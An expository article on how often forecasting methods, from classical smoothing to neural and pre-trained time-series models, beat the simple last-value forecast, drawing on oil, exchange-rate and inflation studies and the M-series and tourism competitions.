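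Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, found that every existing forecast that had beaten the monthly average at one month did worse than the end-of-month price. Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025), in *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, replicated Baumeister and Kilian's work using the end-of-month price as the benchmark. They found no consistently significant gains at short horizons, and again only futures helped at longer horizons.

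### Exchange rates measured the same way

Meese and Rogoff knew about Working's result and used single-day rates for the mark, yen and pound, but monthly averages for the trade-weighted dollar. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, surveyed the later literature and found 19 papers that forecast averages of effective (trade-weighted) exchange rates and 18 that forecast averages of rates between two currencies. Every paper that compared its forecasts with a no-change forecast used the previous period's average as the no-change forecast. At least six of the papers that Jackson and Magkonis pooled are on these lists, so some of the ratios in their collection probably make the models look better than they are.

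*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025) built a daily record of effective rates for all available countries and repeated the comparison in real time. For almost every country, the end-of-month rate forecast the next month's average better than the current month's average did. Models fitted to daily or end-of-month data also did much better than models fitted to monthly averages.

Against the stricter benchmark, exchange rates between two currencies still behaved like random walks, but effective rates did not. Models forecast effective rates better than the benchmark in up to half of the countries. Replacing the monthly average with the latest daily rate also helped much less for effective rates than random-walk theory predicts, which is separate evidence that their daily changes are partly predictable. The result narrows the old consensus but does not overturn it, because traders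 buy and sell individual currencies, while an effective rate is a computed index.

Recent pre-trained models have not changed the picture for individual currencies, as Chronos's losses in Cherif's comparison showed.

### Inflation as trend plus noise

Economists long used the Phillips curve to forecast inflation. It describes how inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian tested such models on American data from 1984 to 1999. They compared them with a simple rule that inflation over the next four quarters would equal inflation over the last four. Neither the versions of the Phillips curve they tried nor the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts were more accurate than this rule.

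James Stock and Mark Watson replied in 2007 that the result depended on the period. They modelled quarterly inflation as a moving trend plus noise, the model for which exponential smoothing is the best forecast, and let the variability of both parts change over time. In the 1970s the trend moved a great deal. After the mid-1980s it barely moved, and noise made up most of the quarterly changes. Their estimates imply a smoothing weight of about 0.7 before 1984 and about 0.35 afterwards.

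The table gives the squared error that this model implies one quarter ahead, relative to the best forecast.

| Period | Smoothing weight | Last quarter's inflation | Average of the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1983 | 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| 1984–2004 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 1.04 |

Repeating the latest quarter's inflation rate was a nearly optimal forecast before 1984, while averaging the last four quarters was poor. After 1984 the reverse was true. Atkeson and Ohanian's rule, which uses the four-quarter average, therefore did well partly because that average happened to suit the period on which they tested it.

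Lower volatility also reduced how much the Phillips curve could improve forecasts. Every method's errors shrank, but it became harder to beat a simple rule. Suppose that in a volatile period unemployment accounts for a predictable movement in inflation of 1 percentage point, unpredictable movements are 2 points, and estimation adds 5 per cent to the model's squared error. The model's relative error is then 0.92. If the predictable movement falls to 0.3 points and the unpredictable part to 1 point, the relative error rises to 0.98. With only 15 or 20 years of data, an advantage of 2 per cent is impossible to tell from luck.

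### The surge after 2020

American consumer prices rose 0.6 per cent in the year to June 2020 and 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table compares two rules for forecasting inflation a year ahead. One repeats the latest annual rate, as Atkeson and Ohanian's rule does, and the other always predicts 2 per cent.

| Year to June | Inflation | Error of repeating last year's rate | Error of always predicting 2% |
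|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 2023 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Over the five years, the constant forecast had a slightly lower average error than the last value, 2.6 points compared with 3.0, but five forecasts are too few to rank the two rules. The last value missed the start of the surge, did better than the constant while inflation was still climbing, and then missed the fall. The invented epidemic in the previous section followed the same pattern.

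During the surge, forecasts that used a smoothing weight suited to calm times lagged behind inflation. If inflation jumps from 2 to 6 per cent and stays there, a weight of 0.35 gives forecasts of 3.4, 4.3 and 4.9 per cent after one, two and three quarters. A weight of 0.7 gives 4.8 per cent after one quarter and 5.6 after two. Stock and Watson's model raises the weight when large surprises persist, so it catches up faster than a rule with a fixed weight, but it cannot predict the jump.

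Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that most of the early surge in inflation came from energy and food prices and from shortages in particular industries, with tight labour markets mattering more later. An economic model given those shocks can explain much of the rise in hindsight. To beat simple rules in early 2021, though, it would have had to predict the shocks themselves, and many of them were movements in commodity prices, for which the last price is a hard forecast to beat.

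## Forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, the organisers collect many series, hide the end of each one, and score everyone's forecasts of the hidden part by the same rules. A method that suits only a few of the series gains little. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, recalls how controversial these competitions were when researchers first held them.

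The headline result is an average across series, so a method that beats the last value overall can do worse than it on some of them. If a method's error is 20 per cent below the last value's on 90 series and 10 per cent above it on the other 10, its average relative error is 0.83. Someone who forecasts only series like those 10 would do better with the last value.

Most competitions also include a seasonally adjusted version of the last-value forecast. To get seasonal factors, the analyst divides each observation by a centred one-year average, then averages these ratios for each season. Dividing the latest observation by its season's factor gives an adjusted last value, and multiplying that by each future season's factor gives the forecasts. For the shop in the opening section, the factors are 0.74, 1.06, 1.35 and 0.84. The last value of 34 becomes 40.3 after adjustment, and the forecasts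 for the third year are 30, 43, 55 and 34. Their average error is 3.3 boxes, against 7 for the plain last value.

### The early competitions

The M competitions, the best-known forecasting contests, are named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The entrants had no data on causes such as prices or incomes. The Box-Jenkins procedure, in which an analyst inspects each series to choose an ARIMA model, took more than an hour per series on average, so its users forecast only every ninth series.

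On those 111 series, the last value had an average percentage error of 22.3 across all horizons, and the deseasonalised last value had 17.8. Box-Jenkins, which took an hour of expert modelling per series, had 18.0. The best method, by the statistician Emanuel Parzen, had 15.4. Adjusting for the season therefore achieved about two thirds of the best method's improvement over the last value, slightly more than Box-Jenkins did.

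The M3 competition, which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000, used 3,003 series and a different percentage error, the sMAPE. The sMAPE divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, so a forecast that is too low gets a slightly larger percentage error than one that is too high by the same amount. The Theta method had the lowest error overall.

| M3 series | Number | Deseasonalised last value | Theta | Ratio |
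|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 17.9 | 16.9 | 0.95 |
| Quarterly | 756 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| Monthly | 1,428 | 16.9 | 13.9 | 0.82 |
| Other | 174 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 0.70 |
| All | 3,003 | 15.5 | 13.0 | 0.84 |

On monthly data, the deseasonalised last value repeats one month's noise in all 18 forecasts, and smoothing removes much of that noise. Yearly figures have less short-term noise to remove and shorter histories for estimating a slope, so the gain was only 5 per cent.

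### Losing on a third of the series

Morlidge (2014), in *Do Forecasting Methods Reduce Avoidable Error?*, compared one-month forecasts from 24 methods with the last value on the 334 monthly industry series from M3. Each method did worse than the last value on more than 30 per cent of the series. The failures were scattered across the collection, not concentrated in a group of series that were hard for every method. Morlidge found this surprising, since experts had produced the forecasts under good conditions.

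This is less surprising given that M3 entrants forecast each series from a single starting point, so each one-month comparison on a series was between just two errors, one per method. Suppose a series varies around a flat level with normally distributed noise, and a method always forecasts exactly that level. The last value is still the closer forecast 35 per cent of the time, when it lies on the same side of the level as the next value and is less than twice as far from the level. On a random walk, a method that departs slightly from the last value in random directions is less accurate than the last value about half the time.

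Good methods would therefore produce a failure rate above 30 per cent, scattered over the series, by chance alone. The reanalysis provides little evidence on whether the methods were unsuitable for particular series. Morlidge's company data are stronger evidence of real failures because they contain many forecasts per product.

### M4: yearly gains and daily losses

*The M4 Competition*, the organisers' report on the next general contest, covers 61 methods and 100,000 series. For the main score, the organisers divided each method's average sMAPE and average MASE by those of the deseasonalised last value, then averaged the two ratios. A method as accurate as the deseasonalised last value scores 1. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained on many series, and scored 0.821.

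| M4 series | Number | Last value, sMAPE | Deseasonalised last value, sMAPE | Winner, sMAPE | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 13.2 | 0.778 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 0.847 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 12.1 | 0.836 |
| Weekly | 359 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 0.851 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.046 |
| Hourly | 414 | 43.0 | 18.4 | 9.3 | 0.440 |
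| All | 100,000 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 0.821 |

The overall winner was less accurate than the last-value forecast on daily data. This barely affected its overall score, because yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95 per cent of the collection. Hourly data have such a strong daily cycle that repeating the last hour's value gives very poor forecasts, and the winner's error was less than half that of even the deseasonalised last-value forecast.

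Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, regressed each series on its own previous value and found coefficients clustered near 1 at every frequency. Trend, rather than persistence, therefore explains why the last value did well on daily data and badly on yearly data. For a random walk, the last value's expected MASE over horizons of one to six years is about 1.8, but on the yearly data it was 3.97. On the daily data it was 3.28 over 14 days, much closer to the expected 2.6.

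Part of the excess comes from how MASE scales errors. Castle and colleagues show that when a series grows by a steady percentage, the MASE of the last-value forecast rises roughly in proportion to the length of the history, because the divisor includes the small changes of the early years. Long, growing series therefore have extra influence on the average. But other methods also beat the last value on yearly sMAPE. Theta, which projects half the fitted slope, had a yearly sMAPE 11 per cent lower than the last value's, and the winner's was 19 per cent lower.

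In the M4 competition, all six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than a simple combination of three smoothing methods, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020).

Castle and colleagues moved the starting point of the forecasts through the last twelve years of the yearly series and found that the ranking of simple methods could change from one period to another, even with 23,000 series.

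### M5: total sales and single products

In the M5 competition, 5,507 teams forecast the next 28 days of daily unit sales for each of 3,049 Walmart products in each of ten American shops (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The organisers summed these forecasts at twelve levels, from single products to the company total, and scored each level by RMSSE weighted by revenue. The smoothing method in the table is the best of the organisers' 24 reference methods.

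| Level | Last value | Seasonal last value | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Winner ÷ last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1.967 | 0.560 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.10 |
| Each shop | 1.880 | 0.718 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.21 |
| Each product, all shops | 1.479 | 1.223 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 0.65 |
| Each product in each shop | 1.253 | 1.176 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.71 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 1.752 | 0.847 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 0.30 |

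Most of the day-to-day change in the company's total sales follows a weekly pattern, and repeating sales from the same weekday of the previous week gives an error 72 per cent lower than repeating the last value. The timing also hurt the last-value forecast, because the history ended on Sunday, 22 May 2016, and the forecast therefore repeated a weekend day's sales for four weeks.

For a single product in a single shop, random variation nearly hides the weekly pattern, and copying last week's sales is only 6 per cent better than copying yesterday's. The winner's ratio of 0.71 equals the theoretical limit for pure noise around a flat level, though the comparison is rough because the scores are weighted averages. Croston's method, using only past sales, scored 0.926 and so achieved nearly nine tenths of the winner's improvement over the last value.

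The winner, an undergraduate, averaged six models for each series. The models were collections of decision trees trained on many products at once, and their inputs included prices, promotions and special events. These inputs helped most where noise was smallest. Adding promotions and events to one smoothing method reduced its error by 25 per cent on total sales but left it unchanged on single products.

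Only 48.4 per cent of the teams beat the last value, 35.8 per cent beat the seasonal last value, and 7.5 per cent beat the best smoothing method. The first figure probably makes the last value look harder to beat than it was. More than half of the teams (2,939) submitted forecasts only during the practice phase, and many had presumably given up before the scored period. Others chose badly among their own entries, since 63.7 per cent of the teams had submitted at least one set of forecasts that would have beaten the last value.

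The revenue weights favoured methods that forecast expensive, fast-selling products well. When Makridakis and colleagues instead ranked the top 50 teams with every series weighted equally, the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th.

### M6: asset returns

The M6 competition, held in 2022 and 2023, covered 100 shares and exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks for a year, entrants stated the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the group, the second fifth and so on. The benchmark gave each asset a 20 per cent probability of falling in each fifth. It is the counterpart of the last-value forecast, because it treats differences between the assets' future returns as unpredictable.

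Only about a quarter of the teams beat this benchmark over the year, and the best team's score was about 2 per cent better than the benchmark's. These results fit the evidence on exchange rates and share prices.

### The tourism competition

*The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared methods on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly tourism series. Methods that used only the past values of each series were more accurate than models that explained tourism through other variables. Three automatic methods forecast well on the monthly and quarterly data, but on the yearly data the last value was hard to beat.

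The documentation of Tcomp, a software package that contains the data, gives results from a later run of four methods. The percentage errors of the last-value forecast match the published ones exactly, while the other methods were run with newer software. The table shows MASE, and for quarterly and monthly data it uses the seasonal version of the last-value forecast.

| Series | Horizon | Last value | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Theta |
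|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 year | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.82 | 1.56 |
| | 4 years | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.87 |
| Quarterly | 1 quarter | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| | 4 quarters | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Monthly | 1 month | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| | 12 months | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

The yearly series did have trends. The last value's error was 2.8 times as large four years ahead as one year ahead, whereas on a random walk it would be twice as large. But half of the yearly series had at most 23 years of history after the organisers held back the last four, and the shortest had seven. With 23 years, growth of 5 per cent a year exceeds the drift threshold only if the yearly shocks are below about 23 per cent, and the last value's average error one year ahead was 21 per cent. The short histories hurt ARIMA most, because its form as well as its parameters must be chosen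 from the data. Theta beat the last value by 12 per cent at four years by extrapolating only half the slope.

Yearly figures can also contain noise that lasts a whole year. One series in the collection fell from 172,654 in 2002 to 116,966 in 2003, then returned to 169,661 in 2004. The last-value method used the low 2003 figure for all four forecasts. Using the 2002 figure instead would have more than halved the error.

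The median monthly series had about 300 months of history, enough to estimate a seasonal pattern well. Even so, the seasonal last value beat the other three methods twelve months ahead. At that horizon it repeats the latest observation, which is both current and from the right month. One month ahead, it repeats a figure that is already eleven months old, and ARIMA reduced the error by 16 per cent by using the more recent months.

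The organisers then opened the same data to the public on Kaggle, and the best entrants improved on the original results. Baker and Howard (2011), in *Winning methods for forecasting tourism time series*, describe the entry with the lowest MASE on the yearly series and the second lowest on the quarterly and monthly ones. Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2011), in *The value of feedback in forecasting competitions*, credit the public leaderboard for the improvement, because it let entrants revise their forecasts after seeing their scores. A working forecaster gets no such feedback about the future, so part of the improvement might not carry over. In M5 the organisers switched the leaderboard off before the scored period.

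### Newer models on the old data

Researchers have since tried newer methods on the same series. On M4, the gains over the 2018 winner have been small. Codesota, a website that tracks published scores, lists an sMAPE of 11.374 for that winner and 11.448 for TimeMixer++, a neural network from 2024. Its list is incomplete, and an ensemble of N-BEATS networks had already reached about 11.1 in 2019, 18 per cent below the score of the deseasonalised last value.

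The software project temporalcv compared nine simple and automatic methods on 4,773 M4 series (*Benchmark Results*, 2025). The last value was best on the daily series, Theta on the yearly ones, and exponential smoothing on the quarterly, monthly and weekly ones.

The M4 outcomes have been public since the contest ended, so methods tested on them later are not forecasting in the original sense. A developer can choose a design because it scores well on those outcomes, and a pre-trained model may have been trained on the same series.

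### Which series the competitions leave out

Gains over the last-value forecast depended more on the type of series than on the sophistication of the method. They were largest for series with strong cycles, such as hourly data and a retailer's total sales. They were moderate for yearly series with a trend, and near 30 per cent at best for the noisy sales of single products. On daily M4 series and asset returns, most entrants would have done better to predict no change.

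How often each type of series occurs in a competition depends on how the organisers choose the series. The 1982 contest filled quotas rather than sampling at random, and M4's mixture of frequencies reflects the available databases rather than the forecasts people need. All the M3 and M4 values are positive, whereas company data such as Morlidge's contain many zeros. M3 also leaves out new products and products about to be withdrawn, and M4 excludes yearly series with fewer than 13 observations.

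Entrants in M4 also did not know what each series measured or when, so they could not use outside knowledge or link related series. M5 provided this information but covered only one retailer and one 28-day forecast period.

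## Machine-learning and pre-trained models

The winning M4 entry, which was partly a neural network, had the lowest error overall but was less accurate on daily series than a forecast that repeats the last value. Learned models often do worse than this forecast when a series is close to a random walk, because the best rule they can learn is to copy the latest observation, and anything else they learn adds error.

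### Why a flexible model loses to copying

A forecast's error is the actual change Δ minus the change d that it predicts. On a random walk, nothing in the past is related to Δ, so on new data

mean squared error = average of Δ² + average of d².

The last-value forecast predicts no change, so d = 0. If a model's predicted changes are typically a fifth as large as the actual ones (d = 0.2), its relative error is √1.04, or 1.02. If they are half as large (d = 0.5), it is √1.25, or 1.12. More training data can bring the relative error closer to 1 but never below it.

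The predicted changes differ from zero because training fits any pattern that lowers the error on past data, and a random walk always contains some by chance. For a linear model that forecasts tomorrow's value from the latest 96 values and a constant, the correct weights are 1 for the latest value and 0 for everything else. With 2,000 training examples, estimating these 97 numbers adds about 97/2,000, or 5 per cent, to the squared error.

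Penalising large weights is a common way to keep a model from fitting chance patterns, but it can backfire when the model forecasts the level of a series. The penalty pulls every weight towards 0, including the weight on the latest value, which should be 1. Suppose a model uses only the latest value, and the penalty shrinks its weight to 0.97. When the series is 20 units above its training average, the forecasts are 0.6 too low. If the series typically moves by 0.5 a day, the model's root-mean-square error is 1.56 times that of repeating the latest value.

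Models built from decision trees have trouble forecasting values outside the range of their training data. A random forest's forecast is an average of values from that data, so if a share traded between 50 and 100 during training and now costs 130, the forecast cannot exceed 100.

### Making copying the default

One remedy is to train the model on changes instead of levels and add its predicted change to the last value. A model that finds no pattern then predicts zero change, which gives the last-value forecast. Penalties on large weights also move the forecast towards the last value, and a forest can forecast values outside the training range. This limits the loss but doesn't remove it, since the three models that Hewamalage and colleagues fitted to the changes of a random walk still had relative errors of 1.02 to 1.05.

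Another remedy is to subtract the last value from every number in the input and add it back to the output. For a linear model this gives

ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ + w₁(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ) + w₂(yₜ₋₂ − yₜ) + …

The model repeats the last observation when all its weights are 0, and forecasts the average of the input when they are all 1/L, where L is the number of input values. Training can therefore set the weights anywhere between these two cases. However, the model no longer receives the absolute level, so it cannot learn that a river's flow returns to 10 units unless the input is long enough to show it.

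Many neural networks instead subtract the mean of the input, divide by the input's standard deviation, and reverse both steps on the output. An output of zero then means the input's mean, which is a poor default for a random walk. With 96 input values, the squared distance between the last value and the mean is on average 31.5 times the variance of one step. The network has to learn to correct for this distance before it can match the last-value forecast.

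### The exchange-rate benchmark

Researchers who design neural networks for long-horizon forecasting mostly test them on the same few public datasets. One of these contains the daily exchange rates of eight countries from 1990 to 2016. By 2022, researchers had reported steadily falling errors on it with several transformers, the type of neural network behind language models.

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added the last value and some very simple linear models to the comparison. NLinear subtracts the last value from the input, as described above. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and gives each its own weights. The table shows squared errors averaged over all days up to the horizon, in units of the training data's variance. FEDformer was the best of the older transformers. The last column is for iTransformer,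 a newer transformer from Liu and colleagues (2024).

| Days ahead | Last value | NLinear | DLinear | FEDformer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.086 |
| 192 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.271 | 0.177 |
| 336 | 0.305 | 0.331 | 0.305 | 0.460 | 0.331 |
| 720 | 0.823 | 1.033 | 0.643 | 1.195 | 0.847 |

FEDformer's root mean squared error was 20 to 35 per cent higher than that of the last-value forecast. Informer, an earlier transformer, had more than three times the last-value forecast's error at 96 days. iTransformer's error was only 1 to 4 per cent higher, as one would expect from a network that copies the last value more exactly.

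The errors of the last-value forecast suggest that the rates are close to random walks. For a random walk, the average squared error over 192 days should be 2.0 times that over 96 days, and over 336 days 3.5 times. The actual ratios are 2.1 and 3.8. Over 720 days the ratio should be 7.4 but is 10.2, so the rates drifted during the test period, and DLinear gained from the drift. This win is weak evidence, though, because the test period of about 1,500 days has room for only two separate 720-day forecasts.

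Among later developers, Nie and colleagues left the dataset out of their main comparison for PatchTST, a 2023 transformer, because the latest price should be the best forecast in an efficient market. Others kept it but did not report the last value's accuracy, so readers could see which network did best but not that the last value was more accurate than all of them.

### Prices, price indices and spreads

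The same difficulty affects methods other than transformers. *Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) compared eight methods with the no-change forecast. Three were statistical: ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a Bayesian vector autoregression, which predicts several series from one another's past. The others were XGBoost and four neural networks. None consistently beat the no-change forecast on two popular datasets of exchange rates and share prices, but many beat it significantly on macroeconomic price indices, which are more predictable.

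The machine-learning models also lost more accuracy than the statistical ones on the volatile series. This fits the arithmetic above, since a more flexible model has more ways to predict changes that do not happen.

The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research found a similar divide across a wider range of assets. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026) applied about a dozen methods to data on shares, bonds, currencies, commodities, options and banks, using only each series' own past values. Every type of method had almost no success in forecasting asset returns. Machine-learning and hybrid methods had some extra forecasting power for indicators of banks' condition and for basis spreads, the gaps between the prices of nearly equivalent assets. Trading tends to close these gaps, so a wide spread usually narrows, whereas a high share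 price need not fall.

The Office of Financial Research's companion post, *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), measures the methods' R² against the historical average. For returns, that average corresponds to the drift forecast of the price, which is often less accurate than the last price. A slightly positive R² therefore does not show that a method beats the last price.

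### Pre-trained models on simple patterns

A pre-trained model does not need to be fitted to each new series, but it has to infer from the input what kind of series it is forecasting, and a couple of hundred values of a random walk often resemble a trend or a slow cycle. In such cases, a model trained on many kinds of series does best on average by forecasting a value slightly different from the last one. These forecasts are better than repeating the last value when the trend is real and worse when the series is a true random walk.

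Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, measured this loss with SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 artificial processes. They generated 1,024 series from each process and had three pre-trained models forecast the next 48 values of each series from the preceding 208. The table gives relative errors, based on absolute errors, for some of the processes.

| Process | Chronos-2 | Moirai | Toto |
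|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Random walk in percentage terms | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Constant level with occasional jumps | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Normal noise around a fixed level | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Random walk, plus an unrelated second series | 1.02 | 4.75 | 4.63 |
| Random walk, plus a second series that reveals its future | 0.98 | 5.06 | 4.96 |

On pure noise, all three models reached the theoretical limit, an error 0.71 times that of the last-observation forecast. On random walks, their errors were 2 to 9 per cent larger than that forecast's, which implies that their predicted changes were roughly a fifth to two fifths as large as the actual ones.

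The second series in the last row is a copy of the first, shifted 48 steps earlier, so a model that used it could forecast perfectly. Chronos-2 hardly used it. Moirai and Toto forecast far worse whenever they received a second series, related or not. If they had ignored it, their errors would have stayed at 1.07 and 1.09. Ghoroghchian and colleagues then trained Chronos-2 further on series of this kind, which lowered its relative error on random walks to 0.77. Further training on all 28 processes at once brought only marginal gains.

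The models also tend to forecast too close to the historical average on series with trends or cycles. Chronos's underestimation of trends is one example. On these series, an unbiased forecast would err towards the average half the time, but Chronos-2 did so in 69 per cent of cases, Toto in 66 per cent and Moirai in 80 per cent. All three underestimated exponential growth. Normalising the input may contribute to this, but it does not prevent a model from forecasting such growth, since extra training only on exponential series cut several of Chronos-2's error measures by more than half.

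A test on real data gave a similar result for related series. Water takes about 14 hours to travel between two gauges on the Delaware River, so the upstream flow helps to predict the downstream flow. Without the upstream data, Chronos-2 had a lower MASE than DLinear (7.16 against 8.82). With the upstream data, a DLinear with just 840 parameters reached 6.69 and Chronos-2 reached 6.74. Ghoroghchian and colleagues did not report the error of the last-value forecast for the river, so the comparison does not show whether either model beat it.

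### TimesFM-3 on nine known processes

Ayush Jain and Rajat Sen, in Google Research's announcement *TimesFM-3* (31 August 2026), describe the model as significantly more accurate than its rivals on the major benchmarks. It has about 330 million parameters, and Google trained it on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested it on series they generated for the study, which could not have been in its training data. They used nine known processes, four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations) and 200 series for each combination, for a total of 7,200. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. They fixed the processes, methods and hypotheses before making any forecasts.

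Two of the processes are seasonal. On the other seven, the study's seasonal benchmark is the last-value forecast. The table gives its MASE and the relative errors of TimesFM-3 and of ARIMA with automatic model selection.

| Process | Last value's MASE | TimesFM-3, 24 obs. | 48 | 96 | 200 | ARIMA, 24 obs. | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a mean (φ = 0.7) | 1.62–1.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
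| Return to a mean, with carry-over of the latest shock | 1.81–1.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Return to a mean, with changing volatility | 1.43–1.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Drift, with correlated changes | 4.13–4.51 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Noisy level with one large shift | 0.80–1.01 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| S-shaped growth | 0.92–5.42 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
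| Intermittent demand | 0.93–1.07 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

When the series returns to a mean, the last value is easy to beat over 12 steps. For φ = 0.7, a forecaster who knew the mean and φ exactly would have a relative error of 0.76. TimesFM-3 and ARIMA came close to this error with 200 observations. With 24 observations, TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate, probably because it is hard to choose ARIMA's form as well as estimate its parameters from so few values.

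Across the seven processes and four lengths, the last value was the most accurate of the study's six main methods in only two cases. One was the drifting series with 24 observations. Successive changes in that process have a correlation of about 0.66, so a method that used this correlation could predict much of the next step. That advantage fades over 12 steps, and with 24 observations the error from estimating the pattern was larger than the gain from using it. The other case was S-shaped growth with 200 observations, where the curve had almost flattened and other methods probably extended its remaining slope.

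The shift in level was ten times the standard deviation of the noise and came 70 per cent of the way through the history. With 24 observations, only about seven followed the shift, and TimesFM-3 and ARIMA did no better than the last value. With longer histories, they could average out some of the noise at the new level. The best possible smoothing would have a relative error of about 0.82, so TimesFM-3, with 0.86 at 96 observations, achieved most of the possible improvement.

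After the shift, the classical methods produced ranges that were meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes but contained 97 per cent or more, because a large jump inflates these methods' estimates of the noise. TimesFM-3's ranges contained 83 to 89 per cent and were about half as wide.

On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's large advantage reflects its near-zero forecasts. On RMSSE, its relative error was 0.83 to 0.89, higher than ARIMA's 0.76 to 0.81.

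### Rarely best, never far behind

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also divided each method's error by that of the best method for the same process and length. This gives 36 ratios for each method, including those for the seasonal processes.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | Seasonal, 200 observations |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | Seasonal, 24 observations |
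| Average of three classical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | Seasonal, 24 observations |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | Seasonal, 24 observations |
| Seasonal last value | 1.20 | 5.65 | S-shaped growth, 48 observations |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | Seasonal, 200 observations |

TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the best method's, while every classical method's error reached at least 2.2 times the best in some case. The worst-case ratios for other pre-trained models were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

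Much of the classical methods' poor performance came from monthly-type series with only two cycles of history, for which automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing almost never fitted a seasonal model. On data generated by an exponential smoothing model, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.14 for repeating the last cycle. Without the two-cycle cases, ARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62. The ratios also depend on which other methods are compared. In a version with random parameters, the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of being given the period. The seasonal benchmark then did much worse on two-cycle series, and the worst ratios became almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA, although ARIMA's forecasts had not improved.

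TimesFM-3's weak point was a seasonal pattern that slowly changes. On this process, its error was 10 to 28 per cent higher than that from repeating the last cycle at all four lengths. With at least four cycles of history, ARIMA's error was 21 to 24 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's.

The robustness also has a limited range. Over steps 25 to 48, TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for ARIMA, even after excluding the S-shaped series on which TimesFM-3 forecast a false decline.

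### Monthly and macroeconomic series

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, so Ebrahim and El-Kotory also forecast the official 18-month test period for 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, each with at least ten years of history. They used the M4 score, on which the deseasonalised last-value forecast gets 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best M4 entry on this sample | 0.831 |
| M4's overall winner | 0.848 |
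| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of three classical methods | 0.868 |
| ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Theta | 0.926 |
| Deseasonalised last value | 1.000 |
| Seasonal last value | 1.161 |

TimesFM-3 improved on the deseasonalised last value by 14 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for an average of three methods that run on an ordinary computer. Four entries from 2018 did better than any pre-trained model.

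Pre-trained models had a larger advantage when the history was short. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory gave every method only the latest 24 months, TiRex had a MASE of 1.03 and TimesFM-3 1.05, compared with 1.10 for the classical average and 1.18 for ARIMA. With 48 months, the classical average did as well as the pre-trained models.

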